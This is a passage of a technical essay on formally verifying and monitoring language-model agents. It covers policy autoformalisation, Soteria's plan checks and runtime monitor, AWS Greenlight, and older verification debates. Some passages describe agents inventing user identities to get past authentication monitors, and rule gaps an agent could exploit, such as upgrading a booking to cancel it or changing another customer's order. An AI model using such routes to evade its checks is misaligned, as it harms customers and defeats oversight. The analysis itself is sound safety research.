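A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness. With the strictest setting, Amazon's checker did not approve 962 of the 1,131 valid statements, or 85%. The last column shows that about one approval in 18 is wrong. Requiring agreement reduced the share of wrong approvals only modestly, so much of the gain in soundness came from approving less.

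An and colleagues defend the tradeoff because a wrong approval can let the chatbot promise a customer something the company doesn't owe, while a withheld approval only sends the answer back for revision or to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a chatbot when staff can take over, but an agent that has to act by itself can do little if the checker withholds most approvals.

Correcting the policy translation by hand helped. In an airline's refund policy, one passage says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and a later one lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model translated both as rules without exceptions:

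- operated ∧ ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund
- denied_boarding ⇒ refund

The two rules can both be true, so a check of the whole policy finds no contradiction. But together they entail that nobody is ever denied boarding on a flight that operates. If a passenger was denied boarding on such a flight, the premises contradict the policy and every conclusion would follow, so the checker tests for "impossible" before it tests for "valid". After several hours of corrections, the checker approved 20 of the 44 valid test statements, up from 11, and none of the 18 that were not valid, down from two. With only 18 such statements, zero errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%.

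### Eighty-eight clinical rules

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate rules that block an agent's actions rather than rules for judging its answers. They work at Sondera, which sells controls for agents. Their test policy has 88 rules for agents that read and write medical records. Another research group wrote the policy with the help of a language model and coded 23 of the rules by hand.

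In Sondera's pipeline, one language model writes rules in Cedar, an access-control language from AWS. A program checks the rules' syntax and names and looks for conflicts and rules that have no effect. Another language model judges whether the rules match the written policy. The paper calls the resulting policies "formally verified", but the formal checks don't establish that match. The paper reports that the pipeline covered more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules did, but not how many of the 88 it covered.

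Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from MedAgentBench, a test of clinical agents, through the rules. In a press release, Sondera (2026) says that the rules "blocked every adversarial unsafe write attempt (99 of 99)". The paper instead counts 99 runs with manipulative prompts in which the agent tried to write to a record at least once. Cedar blocked all 99, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 runs with ordinary prompts in which the agent tried to write.

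An engine that refused every write would have matched the first figure and come close to the second. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes. Because the replay used recorded actions, the agent couldn't respond to a block by asking for confirmation and trying again, as a live agent could. The replay shows that the rules are strict, but not whether they distinguish harmful writes from harmless ones.

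The comments in the published rules show what a translation loses. Rules about how the agent presents itself, explains its clinical reasoning or refuses misuse have no Cedar version, because checking them would take a program that judges text. Other rules were translated only approximately. "Keep queries narrow" became a limit of 50 records per query, which an agent can obey while sending twenty queries. The requirement that a patient exists became a requirement that the agent has come across that patient earlier in the run. The symbol for "the user has confirmed" gets its value from a separate program that reads the conversation, so an error in that program can make Cedar's decision wrong.

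### Ways to test a translation

No solver can compare a formula with an English sentence directly. Researchers have found several indirect tests, and each misses different errors.

**Comparing independent translations.** If two translations of the same rule are not equivalent, a solver can produce a situation where they give different answers. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the text is ambiguous and uses such situations to clarify it. For the booking rule, the solver might return a request made 30 hours after booking and 10 hours before departure. The airline's manager can then say, without reading any logic, whether the agent may grant it.

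Agreement is weaker evidence, because translators can share a misreading. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, formalise that English again and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. The reversed booking rule could pass this test, because in English it becomes "within 24 hours, a booking may be cancelled", and a good translator turns that back into the same wrong formula. A person comparing that sentence with the original rule might notice the missing "only".

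Majority voting has the same problem. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had experts judge 20 security statements and found that choosing the largest group of equivalent translations was unsafe for 25% of them. They propose requiring less than equivalence. A formula used to block actions must be *sufficient*, meaning that everything it allows satisfies the statement. A formula used as an assumption must be *necessary*, meaning that it follows from the statement.

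Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Among the candidate formulas, one requires certificates from both sides and a signed token, a weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credential. A solver orders the candidates by strength. The search for a sufficient formula starts from a strong candidate that a language model accepts. Before each step to a weaker formula, the language model judges whether the extra requests that the weaker formula lets through still satisfy the statement. A wrong "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary, so only a wrong "yes" can admit a violation.

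This search chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. When the same language model judged each whole formula separately, the chosen formula was unsafe in 25% of the cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%. On 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices by hand. They inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged, so there may be more unsafe ones.

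**Test cases.** A tester lists situations with their expected verdicts, as in the table for the booking rule, and checks the formula against them. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) has a language model generate examples that should pass a rule and others that should violate it. An and colleagues also have the solver generate situations from the translated policy, so that an expert can judge whether the policy's writers would agree with the verdict. Tests find errors only in the situations they include, and a language model that misread a rule may repeat the mistake in its tests.

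**Lower and upper limits.** *AutoCedar* (2026) gives an access policy a floor, the requests it must allow, and a ceiling, the most it may allow. A solver checks that the policy allows every request in the floor and none outside the ceiling. If the user marks the list of permitted cases as exhaustive, the floor and ceiling are the same, which settles what "only" means in the booking rule. Checking the floor would also catch a policy that blocks everything.

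In *NOMOS* (2026), every rule is linked to the policy clause it came from, and when a rule blocks an agent's action, the error message includes that clause. An auditor can use such links to look for clauses without a rule and rules without a clause, but the links do not show that a rule states its clause correctly. For example, *Executable Governance for AI* extracted two duties from the European Union's AI Act and merged them into a single obligation. The first duty was to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and the second was to keep records of why sensitive data were necessary. If the merged rule required only the records, both duties would still be linked to a rule, but the duty to verify would be missing from it.

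All of these tests still need someone who knows what the rule is for. *interwhen* (2026) generates checking programs together with proofs that they follow their specification, but a person must decide whether the specification matches the policy's text. Nobody has formally established that the translations in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) are correct, so the paper calls its result "formal program reasoning" and says that readers should not take it for end-to-end verification.

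### Collecting a language model's beliefs

A designer can also try to build the missing knowledge base by asking the language model questions and storing its answers as logical sentences. The answers often contradict each other, and an inconsistent knowledge base entails every sentence, so the designer has to resolve the contradictions before using it.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores each of a language model's answers with a weight for the model's confidence, and adds weighted constraints such as "if it is a bird, it has wings". A solver then looks for the way of marking the answers true or false that violates the least total weight, a problem called weighted MaxSAT. The system also includes relevant stored beliefs in later questions. Both the consistency and the accuracy of its answers improved. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner and colleagues, 2023)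 describes a system called REFLEX. It starts from a question, asks the model for statements that would support or undermine each possible answer, and resolves the contradictions in the resulting network. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy.

Making a set of beliefs consistent can make it less accurate. Suppose a model outputs that penguins are birds (weight 9) and that they do not fly (weight 6), and the constraints include "birds fly" (weight 8). These three statements cannot all be true, so the solver drops the one with the lowest weight and concludes that penguins fly. The result is consistent, but both of the model's original answers were correct and one of them is now wrong.

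Amazon's checker returns the counterexample to the language model so that the model can rewrite its answer, rather than overruling it. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the checker approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Many of the repaired answers had left out a condition, which the counterexample supplied. On the benchmark, the share rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds, and no answer that the checker had labeled "impossible" became valid within five rounds. These figures count the checker's own approvals, so they include any reworded answer that passed only because of a faulty translation.

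After any such repair, the stored sentences belong to the combined system. The language model may never have asserted some of them, and it may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. Only its behavior can show whether it acts on them.

When an agent has access to real accounts, the risk of attack is also a reason not to use its statements as premises at all. An attacker can hide the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may repeat it. *NOMOS* therefore never adds the agent's claims to the facts it checks actions against. It also lets each confirmation count for only one attempt, so the agent has to ask the user again before retrying a failed write.

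## Checking a language-model agent's plan before and during execution

Once an airline has its rules as formulas, a program can check a booking agent's whole plan against them before the agent starts. It can also check each tool call (a request to another program, such as the one that cancels bookings) just before the agent makes it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) do both in *SOTERIA* and test what each check adds. Their results give some idea of how useful a proof about a plan is when a language model carries out the plan.

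Their system, Soteria, works in three stages.

1. For each field of work, such as airline bookings, a language model drafts formulas for the policy and a contract for each tool. People then correct the drafts and add missing rules, which took a few hours per field.
2. For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier tests it. If the plan fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every test, Soteria continues with the one that came closest.
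3. The same language model then acts as the executor. It carries out the task one tool call at a time, while a runtime monitor checks each call.

The planner writes its plan in a formal language, so nobody has to translate it from prose. Someone still has to translate the policy, and that translation can introduce errors.

### A cancellation plan with a missing step

Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system. The states are stages of the procedure, and the steps between them are tool calls. A step can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent may take the step. The plan is therefore contingent, meaning that it branches on what the tools return.

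In He and colleagues' example, a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules are that the agent must first verify that the customer has not yet flown any of the flights, and that the customer must have booked within the last 24 hours. The planner writes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Get-Resv fetches the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
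| CHECK_AGE | Hours-Diff computes hrs, the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel-Resv cancels the reservation | DONE |
| DONE | none | end, request completed |
| NOT_PERMITTED | none | end, request refused |

Each tool has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number. The plan has a contract too. Given a valid reservation number, it cancels the reservation, or leaves it unchanged if the rules forbid cancellation.

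The plan looks sensible, and for most customers it would give the right result. But suppose someone books in the morning, flies the first leg at noon and asks for a cancellation in the evening. The plan cancels the reservation, because none of its steps calls No-Flown, the tool that checks for flights already taken. The rule that it breaks is

∀c: Cancel-Resv ∃c′: No-Flown (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true)

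In words, for every cancellation c there is an earlier (≺) call c′ to No-Flown with the same reservation number (rid) that returned "true".

To test this, the verifier follows every path through the plan and keeps a log for each tool that the formulas mention. Each entry contains the step number, the inputs and the result. The logs exist only inside the proof, since no tool has run yet. At the end of each path, the verifier evaluates the formula on the logs.

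- On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the log of cancellations is empty, so a formula about every cancellation is true.
- On the path to DONE, there is one cancellation, but the log for No-Flown is empty. No call can play the part of c′, so the formula is false.

The verifier rejects the plan and returns the failed formula to the planner. The corrected plan has a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, right after LOOKUP. The plan must also act on the result of the No-Flown call, because the call can return "false", and a plan that ignored the result would still have a path to DONE that breaks the rule.

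### Three tests for every plan

Before any tool has returned a result, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) for every state s, which describes all the values that the plan's variables can have when the agent reaches s. It starts with the plan's inputs and, for each step, adds the guard and the tool's postcondition. Where several steps lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". At DO_CANCEL in the faulty plan, Σ consists of the postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff together with hrs ≤ 24.

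The first test concerns preconditions. For every step that calls a tool a with the inputs v under the guard g, the verifier has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

where Pₐ is the precondition of the tool. This is the legality task from classical planning, with Σ(s) ∧ g as the knowledge base.

The second test is progress. At every state that is not an end state and has outgoing guards g₁ to gₙ, two things must hold:

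- Σ(s) is satisfiable.
- Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The second condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted step. If the planner had written "hrs < 24" and "hrs > 24", the agent would get stuck in CHECK_RULES when a customer cancelled exactly 24 hours after booking.

The first condition rules out branches that the agent can never enter, and it also prevents the precondition test from passing trivially. Suppose the contract for Hours-Diff wrongly states that the result is always above 24. Then Σ(DO_CANCEL) is contradictory and entails every precondition, so the call to Cancel-Resv passes the precondition test whatever its inputs are. The satisfiability check catches this mistake. It would miss the opposite one, a contract in which the result is never above 24, because the unreachable state is then NOT_PERMITTED, an end state. The runtime monitor can catch that mistake because it compares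 every result with the tool's contract and aborts the run if Hours-Diff returns 26.

Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, because a plan that has no loops and never gets stuck must reach an end state. But this rule also excludes "keep trying until it works", which was the only safe plan on the slippery cave floor.

The third test is policy compliance, which the cancellation plan failed. Every formula must be true at the end of every path, including paths that end in a refusal. Some formulas restrict where a value can come from. A refund must use an amount that comes from a lookup of the reservation, so that the agent cannot invent one. To check this, the verifier records which tools' results contributed to each variable. This record shows only that the amount depends on the lookup, so a refund of twice the ticket price would also satisfy the formula.

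None of the three tests checks whether the plan does what the customer wanted. A plan that goes straight from its first state to NOT_PERMITTED calls no tools, never gets stuck and breaks no rule about cancellations, so it passes all three.

Planners passed verification much more often when they could use sub-plans, which are verified procedures for standard requests. A larger plan calls a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan 65 of 68 times, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

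### When the executor leaves the plan

The executor receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but it may call any tool. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of the run so far and evaluates the formulas on the extended record. If any formula is false on that record, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason, for instance that the agent must call No-Flown first. This check takes very little time because the monitor evaluates the formulas on a single short run and does no searching.

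Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the executor can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. This mode accepts only fully verified plans and relies on the proof. Suppose the customer also asks the agent to look up reservation RES456. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan has no such step. The freer mode relies on the monitor, which allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

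A monitor that blocks calls can enforce "cancel only after checking", but it has more trouble with rules that require a later action. For example, one rule for office tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The write itself doesn't break the rule, and if the agent never reads the file, there is no call to block. The monitor can detect the missing read only when the agent finishes. Checking the plan is more useful for such rules because it ensures that every successful path includes the read. Only two of the 98 formulas in the evaluation require a later action.

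### No violations, and half the tasks done

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and command lines. Four language models attempted each task once: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the 828 runs under Soteria violated a formula. The best of the other methods, which included three kinds of runtime guardrail, kept 93% of the tasks in one benchmark free of violations.

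The percentages in the paper translate into these counts for the four models together:

| Benchmark | Runs | Done without guardrails | Of these, without a violation | Done with Soteria, all without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 200 | 111 | 72 | 140 |
| Retail | 456 | 179 | 151 | 259 |
| Toolathlon | 172 | 31 | 9 | 24 |
| Total | 828 | 321 | 232 | 423 |

Soteria's agents broke no formula in 828 runs but left the task undone in 405 of them. An agent can satisfy the formulas without completing the task. All 98 formulas begin with "for every call of this kind", so an agent that never calls a tool satisfies all of them.

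On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria's agents completed more tasks and broke fewer rules. Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks with Soteria and 53.5% without guardrails. Removing violations can't explain that difference, because the 53.5% already includes tasks that Opus completed while breaking a rule. He et al. found that the unguarded Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer over to a human instead of making the change. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when. The sub-plans probably account for some of the improvement, because they gave Soteria's agents worked-out procedures, while the other methods had only the text of the policy.

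On Toolathlon, the agents completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without guardrails. They completed more with Soteria only if one excludes the 22 unguarded completions that included a violation. The most common violation was writing a file without looking at the folder first or reading the result afterwards. A user who mainly wants a correct file may prefer the unguarded agent, though one who has lost data to an overwritten file may not.

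The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at each plan, Soteria's agents completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a monitor that doesn't use plans. The confidence intervals overlap. Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan after every customer message. With Opus 4.6, it raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to 80. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, it lowered the cost from 97 cents to 43.

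### How much the proof contributed

To separate the effects of the parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. "Success" here means the agent completed the task without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, not verified | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan, verified | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
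| Plan, verified, with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans reduced the violations only from 13 to 10, and that drop may be due to chance. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times without guardrails, the number of violations had a standard deviation of about four.

Plans that failed verification explain few of the rule violations. With sub-plans and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in ten of the 50 tasks. In a separate comparison with sub-plans, only three of its plans failed verification. If the share was similar in the run without a monitor, unverified plans could account for about three of the ten tasks. In the others, the executor would have had a plan that provably obeyed the rules but didn't follow it.

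A certificate for a plan applies to a run only if the agent carries out exactly the planned steps. If the agent deviates, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover what the agent did. A classical robot controller may follow its plan almost exactly, but a language model that is free to choose its next call deviates often enough to lose most of the certificate's benefit, even with both the policy and the plan in its prompt.

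The monitor doesn't need this premise, because it checks the calls the agent actually makes. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it only 38% were free of violations. Many of the airline formulas require the agent to look something up before it acts. If the agent skips a lookup, it can easily do the lookup and try again.

The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the final success depends on planning. The closest configuration is AgentSpec, which used the same rules rewritten in its own format. It reached 50% success with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, but its monitor let some violations through, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of using a different monitor.

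### What the zero measures

He and colleagues define a run as conformant if it satisfies every formula in the specification and every tool's precondition. The monitor blocks any call that would make one of the same formulas false, so a correctly working monitor will score 100%, except on the two rules about reading files back. The result confirms that the monitor works and that agents can still finish tasks under it. It can't show whether the formulas misstate or omit a rule.

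He and colleagues also write that, while auditing the results, they corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. A company that wants to deploy an agent should do this, but it makes the test less independent, because the researchers changed the formulas after seeing some of the runs. For a more independent test, someone who has never seen the formulas could check a sample of the runs against the airline's written policy.

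The paper prints all 98 rules in English and in logic, so a reader can look for gaps. Some are easy to find.

- The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without looking at which of the two happened. An agent could pay a family of four $400 for a delay instead of $200, and the run would count as free of violations.
- In one of the unguarded runs, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since the rules allow business-class cancellations. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But none of the 24 airline formulas forbids it. An agent that upgrades the reservation, looks it up again and confirms that the customer has not flown can cancel it with the monitor's approval.
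- To stop agents from deleting important files, a Toolathlon formula forbids any command that contains both "rm", the usual command for deleting, and an ending such as ".csv". The command "cat terms.csv" only displays a file, but it breaks the formula, because "terms" contains "rm".

The first two gaps make the count of zero violations look better than it is, while the third makes the agent's work unnecessarily hard. Violations were counted using the same formulas, so it is unknown how often such cases came up in the 828 runs.

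### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Soteria's monitor reduced completions only slightly on the airline tasks, but monitored agents did much worse in a study described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues. The agents handled customers' transactions in τ-Bench, a benchmark with written procedures much like those of the airline. The monitors blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, agents made up user identities to get past the authentication check, or found another unsafe route to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax", and warn that the finding comes from one study and needs replication.

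Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions in a task and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through in 46% of such tasks. The larger part arises because blocking an action leaves the agent with the same goal and all its other tools. What happens next depends on whether a permitted route exists and whether the agent can find it. An airline agent that forgot to call No-Flown has an obvious route, which is to make that call, but an agent whose customer can't prove who they are has none and the only correct move is to stop.

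Some monitors steer the agent from a forbidden action to a permitted one. Agent-C, which the survey also covers, does this while the language model is still writing its tool call. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The invented identities also suggest a test of Soteria's rules. Its retail formulas require an agent to authenticate the customer before changing an order. As printed, any earlier search for a customer by email or by name and postcode satisfies them. Another formula requires the order to belong to a customer whose profile the agent has opened, but no formula requires that customer to be the one the agent searched for. An agent could look up one person, open another person's profile and change that person's order without violating any formula. Someone who noticed this gap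 could close it by requiring the formulas to refer to the same customer.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a similar commercial service. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations until the customer allows them. A language model drafts rules from the customer's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Once people have approved the rules, the service checks every tool call and blocks any that violate them. The checks run outside the agent's program so that the agent cannot change or bypass the rules.

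Before that, Greenlight logically analyzes the set of rules. It checks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources that the agent should not reach. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) adds that it checks for combinations of access that allow something unintended. For example, permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can email the records to a stranger. Customers can also see which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked, which should expose rules that block nearly everything, as Sondera's clinical rules did.

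People at AWS describe the strength of the result differently. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in his keynote that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation or any way an agent can break a specified rule", as quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. His colleague Bice was more careful in an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, saying that the proof holds only for the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

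Bice's version is the defensible one. If every tool call passes through the checkpoint, then plausibly no agent can break a rule in the form Greenlight enforces. But logic can't rule out that a language model misinterpreted the customers' rules when translating them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the quality of results from the company's policy checker for chatbots depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

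Garman argued for the service by calculating that an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (the exact figure is nearer 37%). A monitor helps against random slips that break one of its rules, but a mistake in a rule has the same effect every time the situation comes up. Bice mentioned an airline with 100,000 booking changes a day. If a misread condition applied to 1% of them, the monitor would allow 1,000 wrong decisions a day, or block 1,000 right ones.

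Bice's example of a rule is that an agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A monitor can enforce this only after somebody has restated it in terms of tool calls, such as "cancel the old flight only after the airline has confirmed a seat on another". The restated rule prevents the agent from cancelling too early, but it doesn't help a passenger whose airline cancels the flight because of a storm while the agent stays idle, because the monitor has no call to block.

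## Comparing the stored rules with what the agent does

A monitor compares an agent's actual tool calls with its rules, but many proofs concern only the sentences that the agent stores. Suppose a checker proves that an agent's rules never permit it to enter a square that it has not proved safe. We can use the proof to predict where the agent will and won't go if its program consults those rules before every move. But the proof would be just as valid if the rules were in a file that the program never opened, and then we could infer nothing from it about the agent's moves.

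A proof about an agent's stored sentences therefore supports a claim about what the agent does only if those sentences control what the program does and the machine carries out the program as written. Researchers argued about both conditions in the 1980s, and the first has become much harder to satisfy now that many agents run on language models.

### Sentences that describe and sentences that cause

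The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, gave the first premise a name, the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any intelligent machine contains structures that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally read them as a statement of what the machine knows.
- They help cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, and they do so whether or not anyone reads them that way.

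Rapaport's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004) gives this wording alongside an earlier one, which adds that the machine reacts only to the "form" or "shape" of the structures. The agent in the cave does not know what a pit is. If a programmer replaced P12 with X7 throughout its knowledge base and program, it would make the same moves.

An agent can meet either condition without the other. One agent might follow a fixed list of moves, with the breeze rules attached as documentation. An observer can read the rules, and they may all be true, but deleting them would not change the agent's moves. Another agent might consult its rules but have a programmer who confused rows with columns, so that P12 stands for a pit in [2,1]. Its sentences cause its moves, but an observer who reads them in the usual way will be wrong about which square the agent treats as safe. A proof from the stored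 sentences would mislead us about both agents.

Smith separated a strong version of the hypothesis (anything that knows must work this way) from a weak one (it is possible to build something that does). He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too. A tester doesn't need to settle whether either version is true, because a certificate requires the two conditions to hold only for the agent being tested. A belief-desire-intention program meets the second condition by design, since its interpreter looks up the stored beliefs and goals each time it selects a plan.

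### Logic as the observer's tool

In his 1980 address *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from a principle of rationality. The principle is roughly that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. This definition doesn't require the agent to store any sentences. The agent physically contains a system of symbols and processes that lets it act as if it had the knowledge.

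Newell argued that no finite structure could be identical to an agent's knowledge. A chess player looking at a position may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without end. The player works out such facts when they matter. He thought logic was the right tool for an observer who wants to establish what a representation contains, but often a poor choice for the agent's own reasoning.

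Newell accepted that predictions made in this way often fail, and took an example from a short story. A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a woman she sees as her rival. Her lover will open whichever door she indicates. Even an observer with a complete list of what she knows and wants can't tell which door she will choose, because she wants him to live but also wants to keep him from her rival. An agent told both to help the customer and to protect the company's money may be just as hard to predict.

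When Newell suggested to John McCarthy that logic was for analysing knowledge and not for reasoning by agents, McCarthy "denied it flat out". Moore gave a fuller reply in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). He agreed that logic is the right tool for analysis, but thought that agents need it too, and gave this problem. Three blocks stand in a row. The first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that isn't green?

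The answer is yes. If the middle block is green, it stands next to the blue one. If it isn't, the first block stands next to a block that isn't green. To see this, an agent must accept that some block has a property without knowing which, recognise that the middle block either is green or is not, and reason through both cases. Moore argued that any system with these abilities is, to that extent, reasoning deductively, whatever data structures its programmer chose. He gave the practical example of a doctor who may not need to decide between two diagnoses if both call for the same treatment.

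Moore also proposed an explanation for why early logic-based problem-solvers were so slow, and it matters for predicting an agent's behavior from its stored sentences. Take the rule "x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y", for whole numbers from zero up. A program that uses the rule forwards, starting from "2 is less than 10", derives that 1 and 0 are also less than 10 and then stops. A program that uses it backwards to show that 2 is less than 10 tries to show first that 3 is less than 10, then 4, then 5, and can continue forever. Both programs use the same sentence, with the same logical consequences, but they differ in their control, the part that selects the next inference, and a list of the agent's beliefs does not include it.

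Moore's argument seems right about what an agent must be able to do when its information is incomplete, but it does not show that the sentences an observer writes down are the ones inside the agent that produce its behavior. If Smith's second condition holds, a proof from those sentences describes part of the agent's mechanism. Until someone has established that it holds, the proof is a prediction in Newell's sense, and a tester has to compare it with what the agent does.

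### A proof about a program and the machine that runs it

Even if the stored sentences control the program, the program still has to run on a physical machine. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that, for this reason, no proof can guarantee how a program will behave. He held that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures.

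1. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises.
2. To reach a conclusion about what a computer will do, the premises must include claims about how its circuits respond to instructions.
3. Those are claims about a physical object. People can support them by observation but can't prove them.
4. No proof can therefore guarantee how a program will perform.

He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

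The article caused an outcry. A letter to the journal, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of distorting the field's practice and goals, in particular by assuming that it aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that program verification was an old practice. Turing and von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948.

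The letter does not refute steps 1 to 3, and no refutation is needed. If a proof establishes that the program meets its specification *provided that* the machine executes instructions as its manual describes, then Fetzer has identified a premise, not an error. A user of a checked proof has to trust that premise, along with the encoder, the compiler and other things. His argument does count against anyone who omits the premise.

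For most agents, the hardware is probably the smaller worry. Engineers often check a simplified, handwritten description of the program rather than the program or the machine itself. Such a description matches the program much less closely than a working processor does, and a mismatch of this kind once caused trouble on a spacecraft.

### Two checks of a spacecraft's agent

NASA built the program Remote Agent to control the spacecraft Deep Space 1 without step-by-step commands from Earth. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two checks of the executive, one before the flight and one after something had gone wrong.

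The executive ran many tasks at once, and they could interfere with each other, for instance if one turned a camera on while another turned it off. Each task therefore had to lock any property it relied on, such as "the camera is on", in a shared table. A separate database recorded what was true aboard the spacecraft. A background process called the daemon compared the table with the database and, if a locked property no longer held, interrupted the tasks that depended on it. When there was nothing to check, the daemon stayed idle until something changed.

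In April and May 1997 the researchers checked this part with Spin, the model checker that Bordini and colleagues later used for agent programs. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to 500 lines of Promela, Spin's input language, and limited the number of tasks and properties. Preparing this model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one week. Spin explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version, and never took more than 20 seconds. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes this first check in more detail.

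They tested two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops. In temporal form: □(property_broken ⇒ ◇tasks_informed).

The attempt exposed five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The first property failed when the daemon interrupted a task while it was releasing a lock. The programmers had protected all the other code against such interruptions, but not the release, so the task ended with the lock still in place.

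One of the three errors that broke the second property became important later. The daemon compared two event counters with the total it had recorded earlier, and went to sleep if nothing had changed while it was busy. If a change occurred between the comparison and the sleep, the daemon slept through it and did not notify the tasks that their property had failed. The researchers suggested putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt.

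The errors Spin found were all present in the real program, and according to the programmers, testing would probably not have found them. But even if Spin had found no errors, the check could not have certified the executive. Nobody had proved that the 500-line version preserved every error in the Lisp code, so the simplification might have removed a fault.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. the next day it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, but the team then noticed that it had not carried out a command. Its executive had stopped, though the rest of the spacecraft, about 96 million kilometres from Earth, was working normally.

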